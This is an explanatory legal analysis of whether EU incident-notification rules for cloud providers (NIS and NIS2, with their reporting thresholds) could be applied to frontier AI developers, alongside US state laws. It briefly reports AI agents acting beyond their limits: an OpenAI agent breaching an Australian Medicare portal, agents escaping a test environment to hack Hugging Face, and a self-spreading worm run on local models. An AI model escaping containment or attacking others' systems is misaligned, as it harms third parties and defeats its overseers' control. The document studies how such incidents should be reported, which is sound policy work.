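# Incident notification duties for frontier AI developers, modelled on the EU's NIS rules for cloud providers: what transfers and what breaks

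## Incident notification, cloud providers and frontier AI developers

Incident notification is a company's legal duty to tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong with its systems. Since 2018, the European Union has applied this duty to cloud providers, which offer computing power, storage or software over the internet, on demand, from a pool that many customers share. Could lawmakers apply the same duty to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models?

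The notification duty combines separate choices about who reports, what triggers a report, how fast it must arrive, who receives it and what happens next. Some of these might suit an AI company unchanged, but lawmakers made others with a different kind of accident in mind.

### What a notification is for

The most obvious purpose of incident notification is emergency help. A cloud provider with an intruder on its network may need technical advice, and the same intruder may be about to try the next company. The present duty comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, whose preamble explains that swift reports help limit the spread of an incident and let the company ask for assistance. The report therefore goes to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a public team that helps contain attacks, or to the competent authority,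 the public body that supervises the company. Whoever receives the early warning should send back initial feedback, within 24 hours where possible.

Notifications also help supervisors decide which providers to investigate. This mattered a good deal under the first version of the regime, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/1148* (2016), usually called the NIS ("network and information systems") Directive. Authorities then had no general obligation to supervise cloud providers and were to act only on evidence that a provider was breaking the rules. That evidence could come from the provider itself, particularly after an incident.

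Learning across an industry takes longer because it requires many reports. A few hundred can show which weaknesses attackers favour. Under NIS2, each member state's contact point sends an anonymised summary every three months to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and ENISA passes its findings to the member states' representatives and CSIRTs every six months. The summaries can leave out names because, as the European Parliament and Council observed in 2016, exchanging good practice doesn't require knowing who reported an incident.

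A notification duty designed for one of these purposes may not suit another. A CSIRT trying to contain an attack needs a few facts immediately, even if some turn out to be wrong. An analyst looking for lessons needs the root cause, which the company may not know for weeks. NIS2 therefore requires reports in stages, starting with a brief early warning and ending with a full account. The European Parliament and Council added that member states should ensure that reporting does not divert staff from handling the incident.

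A company that wants help from an authority has reason to be frank about its mistakes, but if the authority also supervises the company and can punish those mistakes, the company's lawyers will want to review the notification before it is sent. NIS2 addresses this in a single sentence, which provides that the "mere act of notification" must not increase the company's liability. Read literally, this protects the act of reporting but leaves the underlying security failure as punishable as before, so it probably removes only part of the reason to hold back.

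Customers and other businesses have an interest in hearing about a threat, but the company that reported it may lose customers if authorities publicize it. Under the 2016 NIS Directive, authorities should balance these interests and preserve "informal and trusted channels" of information. They should also keep product vulnerabilities strictly secret until a fix is released.

Under the NIS Directive, companies reported only the most serious incidents, which left an incomplete picture of the threats, according to *Defining the reporting threshold for a cybersecurity incident under the NIS Directive* (Schmitz-Berndt, 2023). When the EU institutions negotiated NIS2, they agreed about reporting serious incidents but disagreed about reporting threats, near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and incidents whose harm had not materialised. Schmitz-Berndt, a legal scholar at the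 University of Luxembourg, argues that companies should report incidents without harm on the same terms as harmful ones. Authorities would see more of what attackers are doing, and companies would find it easier to tell whether an event is reportable. This seems right for learning, but it is less clear for emergency help, since a team that receives reports of every thwarted attack has to search them for attacks still under way.

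### From the NIS Directive to NIS2

Telecoms companies and banks had reporting duties before cloud providers did. The NIS Directive was the first EU cybersecurity law to cover multiple sectors. *Incident notification for DSPs in the context of the NIS Directive* (2017), ENISA's guide for companies and national authorities, traces the directive's approach to a 2009 European Commission paper on large-scale cyberattacks and the EU's 2013 cybersecurity strategy. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2015, and the Parliament and Council adopted the directive in July 2016.

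It covered "operators of essential services", which ran things like power grids, hospitals and banks, and "digital service providers" (the DSPs of ENISA's title), which were online marketplaces, search engines and cloud providers. Lawmakers chose what they called a light touch for the digital group, with milder security requirements and supervision only after the fact. ENISA reported that people in the field found this idea poorly explained. It also worried that being too lenient with cloud providers would make it harder for authorities to follow up serious incidents.

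The NIS Directive required member states to write its rules into national law by 9 May 2018. Cloud providers had to report any incident with a "substantial impact" on their service. The directive listed five indicators of impact without much detail, and ENISA found that even the plainest, the number of users, could mean visitors, registered individuals or corporate customers, depending on the business. The European Commission's *Implementing regulation 2018/151* (2018) set the levels of impact above which a provider had to report. It applied from 10 May 2018 and, as a regulation, needed no national law to take effect.

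In December 2022 the Parliament and Council replaced the NIS Directive with NIS2. Their main complaint, given in the preamble, was that member states had used their discretion so differently that a company working across borders could face conflicting requirements. They also considered the distinction between essential operators and digital providers obsolete, because it did not reflect how much society depended on each. NIS2 drops the distinction and lists cloud computing in its annex of highly critical sectors, along with energy and banking.

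NIS2 replaced the NIS Directive on 18 October 2024, but the 2018 thresholds applied until 6 November. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) replaced them when it entered into force on 7 November, as the law firm Hunton noted in *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers*. The regulation specifies when an incident is "significant", NIS2's term for reportable, for cloud providers and several other kinds of digital business.

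Cloud providers currently report incidents under Regulation 2024/2690 and the national laws that implement NIS2, but these rules may change. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed a negotiating position on simplifying the EU's rules for data protection, privacy and cyber reporting (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The package, called the Digital Omnibus, now goes to negotiations with the Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), and the existing rules apply in the meantime.

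### The vocabulary of security and of AI

The cloud rules are based on four properties of a secure system. Its data and services are there when people need them (availability), have not been improperly altered (integrity), are genuine and come from where they appear to come from (authenticity), and can be seen only by people with permission (confidentiality). NIS2 defines an "incident" as an event that compromises any of the four, whether for data or for the services that run on a network. A "near miss" is an event that could have done so but was prevented or did not come about. The NIS Directive defined an incident more narrowly, as an event with an "actual adverse effect" on security.

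Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on hardware they control, run the model there, and sell access through an interface. They can monitor customers' requests and the model's answers, and can cut a customer off. Release means making a model available to people outside the company, either through an interface or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer see who runs them or withdraw them.

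Developers run evaluations before a release, and often after it, to test what a model can do and how it behaves. Many evaluations now involve agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human direction.

Some AI incidents are easy to describe in security terms. Theft of the weights compromises confidentiality, tampering with them by an intruder compromises integrity, and an interface outage compromises availability. An impostor who serves a doctored model under the developer's name compromises authenticity. Misuse, meaning harmful use of a working model by a person who has access to it, is harder to classify. A customer who gets a model to help with a fraud has arguably compromised none of these four properties, since the service did what it does for everyone else. Unintended model actions, which neither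 the developer nor the user asked for, may or may not compromise one of them, depending on what the model does and to whose systems.

### Why the cloud is a plausible model

The EU covered cloud providers because many businesses depend on them. The European Parliament and Council wrote in 2016 that these businesses may not have an alternative at hand, so one disruption could stop the services they provide. ENISA gave the example of an attack on a cloud provider that disrupts a financial system. A bank would report its own disruption, but without a report from the cloud provider, the authorities would not learn the cause.

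Much of this carries over to frontier developers. They are few and large, and other companies build products on their models. When one of those products starts to behave strangely, the company that built it sees only the model's outputs, while the developer has the logs and weights that might explain the change. The bank in ENISA's example was in much the same position.

Both industries also work across borders. Partly because of this, the EU closely aligned its rules for cloud providers across member states, and NIS2 keeps that approach. With AI, the distances can be even greater. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes how an agent belonging to OpenAI, an American company, breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system. An Australian notification duty limited to domestic companies would not have covered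 the breach.

The cloud duty is also a practical model because it has been running for eight years and lawmakers have already had to fix it once. Anyone drafting a duty for AI can see which parts caused trouble.

The comparison is weakest for developers that publish their model weights, because they look more like software makers than cloud providers. The European Parliament and Council left software makers out of the 2016 directive, noting that product liability rules already covered their products.

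### Where the comparison comes under strain

Cloud rules measure harm to a service and the people who use it. Many AI incidents harm outsiders, or have not harmed anybody yet.

On a quick reading, NIS2 seems to cover both harm to outsiders and harm that has not happened. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the provider, or considerable damage to other people or companies. But Article 23 of NIS2 applies this test only after two others. First, there must be an incident, which means that one of the four security properties has been compromised. Second, the incident must have a significant impact on the provision of the company's own services.

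If an agent escapes a test environment and hacks another firm, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, that firm has suffered an ordinary security incident, but the developer's own service may still be running perfectly. A lawyer could argue that the test environment was itself a compromised system, which might be enough for an "incident", but the link to the provision of the developer's services would still be weak.

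Harm that has not yet happened is also difficult to assess. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave them unused for months, during which there is no outage and no victim to count. The words "capable of causing" help here, but somebody still has to judge what an unidentified person could do with the stolen model. A cloud provider with a failed data centre can at least start from the number of customers affected and the hours lost.

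Some laws impose reporting duties directly on AI developers, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out of the limits set for them. They also judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition the three states share.

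## Who has to report

Whether a cloud provider has to report under NIS2 depends on what it sells and how large it is. Its location determines which country's authority supervises it. AI laws mostly start from the computing power a company used to train its model, so they can cover different companies.

### The legal definition of a cloud service

The NIS Directive had a short definition of a cloud service. *Digital service providers*, guidance from the ICO, which regulates these services in the UK, describes the UK version as a digital service that gives customers access to a pool of computing resources that must be scalable, elastic and shareable. NIS2 keeps those elements and adds that the service must offer "on-demand administration and broad remote access".

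NIS2 explains most of these terms in its preamble. Computing resources include servers, storage, software and applications. A pool is scalable and elastic if the provider can assign more capacity when demand rises and release it when demand falls. It is shareable if many customers use the same equipment but the provider processes each customer's work separately. Broad remote access means that customers can reach the service over a network from ordinary devices such as phones and laptops. On-demand administration means, roughly, that customers can give themselves server time or storage without involving the provider's staff. *When is a cloud also legally a cloud?*, an article from BvD, a German association of data protection officers, describes a "digital service" as one that a company provides electronically, at a distance and at the recipient's individual request.

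The preamble also lists types of cloud service, including software as a service, which means programs that the provider runs and customers use over the internet. This category is broad, ranging from payroll systems to photo storage.

Walden and Michels, cloud-law researchers at Queen Mary University of London whose project was funded by Microsoft, questioned in *Getting Critical* (2022) whether the law should cover every cloud service. The Commission's 2013 proposal had focused on services that other online services depend on. The final NIS Directive instead relied on businesses' dependence on the cloud and their lack of alternatives, which Walden and Michels called a "remarkably weak basis" for regulating all cloud services. Three companies held around 60% of the market for rented computing infrastructure, so a lack of alternatives was plausible there, but the cloud software market had many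 smaller suppliers. Customers also use cloud software for anything from advertising to backups, and some of those uses are much more critical than others.

Microsoft had an interest in that conclusion, but the argument seems sound, because a rule for all cloud software treats trivial and essential products alike. NIS2 kept software as a service in scope anyway, and a chatbot would most easily fall under the directive through that category.

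### Size and home country

The NIS Directive and NIS2 both leave out most small cloud providers. NIS2 generally applies to medium-sized and larger companies. The hosting blog post *NIS2 for hosting providers and their clients* puts the threshold at roughly 50 employees or annual turnover above €10 million, though the full test also includes the balance sheet. The cut-off for cloud providers was much the same under the NIS Directive. NIS2 made a bigger change for operators of essential services, which member states previously had to identify.

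The European Parliament and Council made exceptions to include some small companies in the listed sectors, such as those that are a member state's only provider of an essential service or whose disruption could significantly affect public safety. Cloud providers above medium size are "essential entities", which authorities supervise continuously. Medium-sized ones are normally "important entities", which authorities investigate only when something suggests a breach.

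Frontier developers would easily exceed the size threshold. A small firm that adapts an existing model could fall below it, even though a team of ten can run a capable agent.

Cloud providers operate in many countries at once, so NIS2 gives each one a single home country, whereas telecoms companies answer to every member state where they provide services. A cloud provider's home country is where it mainly takes its decisions about cybersecurity risk. If it takes them outside the EU, or nobody can determine where, the next test is where it carries out its cybersecurity operations, then where it has the most employees in the EU. The location of the servers is not decisive. If an American developer ran all its security from San Francisco and had 300 employees in Dublin and 100 in Paris, its home country would be Ireland, even if its European customers used a data centre in Sweden.

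A cloud provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative if it offers services there. The representative must be in a member state where the provider offers services, and that state has jurisdiction. The provider gives the representative a written mandate, which covers incident reporting. If it appoints nobody, any member state where it provides services can take legal action against it. Taking orders in a local language and currency might count as offering services, but having a website that people in the EU can open does not count on that basis alone.

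These rules would transfer to AI almost unchanged. Many frontier developers are based outside the EU, and a company in the middle of an incident shouldn't have to work out which of 27 countries to notify. But a representative can do little more than pass on messages if the engineers who understand the incident are on another continent.

### Are model developers already cloud providers?

A hosted chatbot fits most of the NIS2 definition. People reach it from phones and laptops, and the developer runs it on shared servers, processes each conversation separately and adds capacity when demand rises. On-demand administration, which BvD treats as a mandatory criterion, is harder to show. Somebody who types a question isn't allocating server time in any ordinary sense, but neither is somebody who uses web-based email, and the preamble includes software as a service without qualification. A business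 account whose administrator adds users and sets spending limits would fit better than a free consumer account.

The case is stronger for an API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. A customer can open an account and go from ten requests a day to many thousands without speaking to anyone. The developer typically charges by the amount of text processed, which is close to selling computing time. An objection that the customer is buying answers and has no interest in the computers behind them would probably fail, because it would also exclude a lot of ordinary cloud software.

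A developer that only publishes weights is almost certainly not a cloud provider. People who download the weights run the model on their own machines or on servers they rent from someone else, so the developer gives them no access to a pool of computing resources. A company that hosts the downloaded model for paying customers may well be a cloud provider, in which case the duty to report would fall on that company even though it had no part in training the model.

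*OpenAI's cybersecurity is probably regulated by NIS*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a self-described non-lawyer, argues that ChatGPT is an online search engine under the earlier EU and UK rules because it can search the web on request and return links. The author finds it less clear that an API counts as a cloud service.

The search-engine argument is probably stronger under NIS2. The old definition required a service to return links, but NIS2 uses a 2019 regulation's definition, which allows results in any format. Denmark's version, as translated by the Danish Agency for Digital Government, covers queries by "keyword, voice search, phrase, or other input", which describes a chatbot prompt well enough. This is an amateur's reading of the law and doesn't bind any authority.

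NIS2 also covers research organisations, which the preamble describes as focusing on applied research or experimental development in order to exploit the results commercially. Some AI labs might fit that description, including ones that only publish weights. But research organisations do not have to appoint a representative, so this category would probably miss a lab with no establishment in the EU.

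Even if a developer accepts that it is a cloud provider, it would be one because of its hosted products. A model in internal testing is not yet a service to anyone, and NIS2's separate category for data centres excludes those a company runs for its own purposes. Classifying OpenAI as a cloud provider would therefore not have settled whether it had to report its agents' escape from a test.

### How AI laws choose companies

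The EU's AI Act requires incident reports from providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model is capable enough for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria such as the model's abilities and its number of business users. The Act generally does not cover testing before release.

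The three American state laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (word fragment) in the training text. A model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is enough for the EU's presumption but less than a third of the American threshold.

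California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model using more computing power than the threshold, or has started training one and intends to use that much. Computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the total. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same test, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses it with slightly different wording.

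A company can therefore become a frontier developer when it starts training, months before it has a customer. This suits AI better than the cloud rule does, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and an unreleased agent can escape. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably does not count as a frontier developer in California or New York, whose definitions depend on how much computing power the company itself used.

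All three states also define a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. If a developer fails to report, however, California and New York provide for fines only if it is large. The version of the Illinois bill that preceded the final act did the same. A start-up with billions from investors and no product could therefore train a model above the threshold, fail to report an incident and face no fine under these provisions.

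New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research on AI models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, even if the developer is based elsewhere. The states have no equivalent of the EU's single home country, so a developer may have to report the same incident to all three.

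New York and Illinois have something like the EU's register of cloud providers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that identifies the company and its main owners, and renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. An authority that knows which companies are covered can at least ask those that have reported nothing whether they have had a reportable incident.

Computing power is a reasonable way to identify frontier developers, but the number of companies above a fixed threshold will grow. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, while analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders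 can verify it. A computing threshold is weaker than the cloud rule on verification, because outsiders can often find a company's headcount and turnover in its accounts but usually have to estimate how much computing power went into a model.

### Who sees an incident first

When a model harms someone, the developer that trained it may be only one of several parties involved. A cloud host supplies the servers, another company builds a product on the model, and a user gives that product a task. Each party has different information about the incident.

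If someone steals a model's weights, the first sign might be unusual traffic leaving rented servers, which the cloud host could notice before the developer does. If someone misuses the model, a developer that runs it itself can see the prompts and answers. But if the user came through another company's product, that company is more likely to know who the user is.

When an agent acts outside its instructions, the victim may be the first to notice. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had breached its systems, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were responsible. The dates don't show which company noticed first, but the public knew about the attack for five days without knowing where it came from. A report from the victim would have described the attack, and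 a report from the developer would have identified its source.

The information needed to explain an incident, like the first signs of it, can be spread across different parties. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as training and design choices, contextual factors, such as the agent's working conditions, and errors in the agent's own "cognition". The developer knows most about the training, while the company that deployed the agent knows which tools and data it had. Whoever kept the logs, which could be either company, has the best chance of reconstructing what the agent did at each step.

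This is manageable under cloud law partly because many cloud customers are regulated themselves. In ENISA's example, the authorities can receive one report from a bank and another from its cloud provider. Walden and Michels add that financial firms typically have to meet security requirements throughout their IT supply chain, which can affect cloud providers through contract negotiations. A bank that needs information for its own report has a good reason to insist on a contractual right to it.

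Companies that build on AI models often have no such duty. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. A bank would still be subject to banking rules. A recruitment agency whose AI assistant starts sending applicants' files to strangers might have to report a data breach, but New York's AI law would not require it to report the model's behaviour.

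### Open weights and smaller developers

The state laws still apply to a developer that publishes its model's weights. Whether they cover a developer depends on training, and they define deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. The EU's AI Act likewise does not exempt open models from its systemic-risk duties. But a developer can report only the incidents it finds out about, and when the model is running on someone else's computer, it may well learn of an incident from the news.

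NIS2 has the opposite problem, since it may cover the company that hosts an open model but not the developer that could explain the model's behaviour. Walden and Michels criticised this split between software as a service and software as a product before it had much to do with AI. Lawmakers had cited product liability as their reason for leaving software makers out, but Walden and Michels considered it a complicated and indirect way to improve security, and wrote that the regime had largely fallen into disuse. The EU has since adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which imposes security duties on makers of digital products, though how far it applies to a file of model weights is a separate question.

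In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting should cover the whole supply chain. Their post summarises a memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab on New York's law. They argue that open weights prevent developers from observing incidents, and that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for agents. They think a better test of risk would consider how autonomously a system acts, where people deploy it and which tools it can use.

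Matias and Zhang's most striking example comes from June 2026, when researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm (a program that spreads itself between devices) that adapted its strategy as it spread. They also point out that companies and individuals had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) supports the same conclusion for a different reason: people use general-purpose models in so many settings that the harms, and the people harmed, vary widely.

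The worm is good evidence that dangerous incidents need not involve a frontier developer, but weaker evidence for replacing the compute threshold. A developer knows how much computing power it plans to use before training begins, but it often can't know what tools a customer will connect to its model two years later. Autonomy and tool use seem better suited as criteria for a separate duty on whoever deploys the agent. That duty would need a size cut-off or a high threshold for harm, because a rule that covered every small business with an AI assistant would repeat the overreach that Walden and Michels saw in the cloud rules. They also warned that large companies can bear compliance costs most easily.

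Matias and Zhang note that no standards exist for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards, so reports from different companies may be hard to compare. They also want public infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, which would matter most to companies without a legal department. Both points apply however wide the duty is.

California's legislators anticipated part of this problem, writing in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. For now, all three states give the public a channel for reporting critical safety incidents. California and Illinois also encourage frontier developers to report incidents with their less powerful models.

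NIS2 gives more protection to organisations that report voluntarily. Any organisation, including one outside the directive's scope, can report a significant incident, a threat or a near miss, and the authorities cannot impose extra obligations on it for reporting. They may deal with mandatory reports first.

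## When a cloud incident becomes reportable

Cloud services fail in small ways all the time, and an authority has no use for a report on every slow server. The NIS Directive therefore required a report only when an incident had a "substantial impact" on the service. Article 16(4) listed five parameters for judging that impact:

- the number of users affected, particularly those who rely on the service to provide services of their own
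- the duration of the incident
- the geographical spread of the area affected
- the extent of the disruption to the service
- the extent of the impact on economic and societal activities

The directive gave no numbers for these parameters. ENISA gathered views from 22 member states and 20 digital service providers on how the parameters could work, partly to help the Commission write more detailed rules. Those rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/151* (2018), explained how to measure each parameter.

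A provider had to be able to estimate either how many customers with contracts were affected or, from earlier traffic, how many people had been using the service. An incident's duration ran from when the service stopped working properly until it recovered. "Properly" covered all four security properties, so an incident could continue while the service was online, for example if an intruder was reading its data. To assess geographical spread, the provider had to identify whether the incident affected its services in particular member states. To assess disruption, it had to identify which of the four properties the incident had impaired.

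Economic and societal impact was the vaguest parameter. The provider had to use information such as the kind of contract it had with its users to judge whether they had suffered significant losses, for example to their health, safety or property. A company that sells storage to hospitals should expect different losses from a company that stores personal photos.

### The 2018 thresholds

The regulation also described four situations in which the impact was always substantial. Any one of them was enough:

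- The service was unavailable for more than 5,000,000 user-hours.
- Data or services lost their integrity, authenticity or confidentiality, affecting more than 100,000 users in the EU.
- The incident created a risk to public safety, public security or life.
- At least one user in the EU suffered material damage of more than €1,000,000.

The European Commission described this list as non-exhaustive, so an incident could meet none of its four criteria and still be substantial under the five parameters. But a company deciding whether to report would probably have looked at the numerical thresholds first, and often would have considered nothing else.

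A user-hour is one affected user in the EU for 60 minutes, so the total is the number of affected users multiplied by the hours of outage. If 2 million users lost access to a service for 2.5 hours, the total was exactly 5,000,000 user-hours, and the provider did not have to report the outage because the rule required more than 5,000,000. A three-hour outage would have reached 6,000,000 and been reportable.

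An outage at a chatbot with 100 million EU users would reach the threshold of 5,000,000 user-hours in three minutes, so any longer outage would be reportable. An accounting service with 50,000 users would have to be down for more than 100 hours, just over four days, before the outage became reportable, even if it happened in the last week of the tax year.

These results depend heavily on who counts as a user. The chatbot's 100 million users might be everyone who opens it in a month. If only 2 million of them would normally be using it when it fails, estimating users from traffic data could make the outage reportable after 2.5 hours instead of three minutes.

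Business customers cause a similar problem. A provider might sell to 5,000 companies with 400 employees each. If it counts the employees, it has 2 million users and the limit is again 2.5 hours. If it counts contracts, it has 5,000 users and could be down for 1,000 hours, almost six weeks, before the outage alone required a report. The regulation seems to have allowed either method.

User-hours have the advantage of putting a long outage for a few people and a short one for many on the same scale. But they give an hour without a game the same weight as an hour without a hospital's patient records. The separate test for risks to safety and life partly made up for this, but only if the cloud company knew what its customers used its service for.

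### What a provider cannot see

A cloud provider often doesn't know the full impact of an incident. In the 2018 regulation, the European Commission therefore let providers assess incidents using information they could already access, without having to collect more. The UK's rules went further. A provider had to notify only if it had access to the information needed to assess the impact, as the ICO (2021) explained in a consultation on its reporting thresholds.

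A company that rents out servers knows how much computing power each customer uses, but it may not know whether the machines dispatch ambulances or run a game. *Optimising NIS2 risk management and reporting compliance* (2024), a paper from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, calls the usual division of work a "shared responsibility model", in which the provider looks after the buildings, hardware and network, while customers set their own access controls and permissions. Without a limit on what it had to find out, a provider might have had to ask thousands of customers about their losses during an outage or search their data for clues, and customers would object to such a search even more than the provider would.

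The limit left a gap in reporting, because cloud providers often know least about the harms that matter most to the public. A customer could lose €2 million without the provider learning of it. UK law fills part of this gap. According to the ICO's guidance for digital service providers, *Incident reporting*, an operator of an essential service must tell its own authority when a cloud provider's incident significantly affects the continuity of that service. Customers outside the regulated sectors have no such duty.

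The same limit would excuse much less for a developer that runs its own chatbot, since the developer can usually see the prompts and answers. The limit might also encourage developers to keep fewer logs, because a company cannot access information it never stored. A lawmaker who copied the limit into an AI law would probably also need to require developers to keep certain records.

### The present thresholds

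Regulation 2024/2690 replaced the four situations with a longer list. Some of its tests apply to every kind of digital business that the regulation covers. Under Articles 3 and 4, a provider must report an incident if:

- it has caused, or is capable of causing, a direct financial loss to the provider of more than €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower
- it has caused, or is capable of causing, the exfiltration (removal by an outsider or insider) of the provider's trade secrets, which might include model weights
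- it has caused, or is capable of causing, a death or considerable damage to someone's health
- somebody has gained unauthorised access, apparently with malicious intent, that is capable of causing severe operational disruption
- it is one of a series of smaller incidents that have happened at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the financial-loss test

Article 7 adds four tests for cloud providers:

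- A cloud service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.
- Availability is limited for more than 5% of the service's EU users, or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller, for more than an hour.
- A suspected malicious action compromises the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data related to the service, however few users this affects.
- Such data is compromised for any reason, with an impact on more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller.

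The two financial limits are equal at a turnover of €10 million. Most providers large enough to fall under NIS2 earn more than that, so their limit is €500,000. The European Commission counts overtime, lawyers, forensic work, lost revenue and compensation to customers, but not fines, insurance premiums or upgrades after the incident. A developer with €10 billion in annual revenue takes in €500,000 about every 26 minutes, so a serious investigation could exceed the limit on staff and legal costs alone.

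The user limits work the same way. The 5% and 1 million limits are equal for a service with 20 million EU users, and the 1 million limit applies to any larger service. For the chatbot with 100 million users, that limit is 1% of its users.

A complete outage counts as lasting from when the service becomes fully unavailable until it returns to its previous level, so a service that is down for 20 minutes and then barely usable for another 15 has passed the 30-minute limit. Scheduled maintenance does not count.

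Limited availability usually means that a service is considerably slower than normal or has lost some of its functions. This describes an overloaded chatbot reasonably well, but not one that responds promptly and gives dangerous advice because of a faulty update. That incident would have to qualify under one of the other tests.

The Commission also changed how providers count affected users. A provider must now include both its contractual customers and the people associated with its business customers, so the company with 5,000 contracts covering 2 million employees can no longer choose the smaller number. If a provider can't calculate how many users an incident has affected, it must use its estimate of the highest possible number. That estimate can put it over the reporting threshold, whereas under the 2018 regulation missing information could excuse it from reporting. The old wording about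 information a company can't access remains only in the preamble, where it applies to damage to health.

### The same incidents under both regulations

Some incidents that were reportable in 2018 would not be reportable today. The table assumes that only the test shown applies and that each outage affects the whole service.

| Incident | 2018 thresholds | Present thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million users lose access for 2.5 hours | Not reportable: exactly 5,000,000 user-hours | Reportable once the outage passes 30 minutes |
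| 2 million users lose access for three hours | Reportable: 6,000,000 user-hours | Reportable once the outage passes 30 minutes |
| A chatbot with 100 million users is down for 10 minutes | Reportable: about 16,700,000 user-hours | Not reportable |
| A service with 50,000 users is down for a day | Not reportable: 1,200,000 user-hours | Reportable once the outage passes 30 minutes |
| An attacker copies the data of 80,000 users | Not reportable: below 100,000 users | Reportable, whatever the number of users |
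| A configuration error exposes the data of 200,000 of a service's 10 million users | Reportable: above 100,000 users | Not reportable: the limit is 500,000 users |

For complete outages, the present rule is stricter than the old one on services with fewer than 10 million users and more lenient on larger ones, since 10 million users without service for half an hour is 5,000,000 user-hours. The largest chatbots would be well above that size. The chatbot in the table could be down for half an hour before its provider had to report the outage, ten times longer than under the old rule.

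For accidental data exposure, the reporting threshold is now higher for services with more than 2 million users, because 5% of their users is more than the earlier threshold of 100,000. If an attack is suspected, the exposure is reportable regardless of how many users it affects.

The current list no longer includes the test for damage of more than €1,000,000 to a single user. The Commission now describes its criteria as exhaustive, so a customer's loss of €3 million is not reportable unless the incident meets another test, for instance because the provider has to pay compensation. The list also drops the words "public safety" and "public security", leaving only death and damage to health. It is therefore a worse starting point for AI than the old list in at least one respect, because it measures financial harm by the provider's losses and not by other people's.

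### Harm that has not happened yet

The 2018 thresholds required harm that had already occurred, except for the one covering risks to public safety, public security or life. In Regulation 2024/2690, every general test except the one for recurring incidents also covers harm that an incident "is capable of causing".

The clearest reason for this is an attacker who breaks in and waits, such as the European Commission's example of someone who "pre-positions" themselves in a provider's network to disrupt its services later. Under the 2018 thresholds, an intrusion that had caused no outage and touched no customer data would probably not have been reportable, and by the time it was, the authorities would have lost their best chance to help.

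The words "capable of causing" extend the duty to the possible consequences of a real compromise. They do not make every attempted attack reportable, and a phishing email that the provider's filter blocks remains a near miss. The cloud-specific tests in Article 7 still require an actual outage, slowdown or compromise of data.

The regulation does not specify how likely the harm must be. Suppose an intruder gains access to a system that controls a whole data centre, but appears to want only to mine cryptocurrency. The access is capable of causing severe disruption, though it may be unlikely to do so. A cautious provider would report it. Another might cite the preamble, which refers to incidents that could cause serious harm "based on [the provider's] initial assessment", and decide that this one could not.

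DIGITALEUROPE wanted the Commission to replace "capable of" with "is likely to" in the financial test. It argued that a response team can't completely rule out a financial loss in the first 24 hours and would therefore send unnecessary notifications. This is a fair criticism of a financial test, because losses take time to calculate. The criticism is much weaker when the incident is a hidden intruder, because the provider may not know what the intruder is likely to do and the authority may know more.

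### The industry's objections

The Commission's draft of the regulation, published in June 2024, set considerably lower thresholds. A loss of €100,000 or a complete cloud outage of 10 minutes was enough. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) listed two more tests from the draft. An incident could qualify if it caused considerable reputational damage, especially if the media had reported it. Two minor incidents with the same root cause within six months also counted as one significant incident, whatever they cost.

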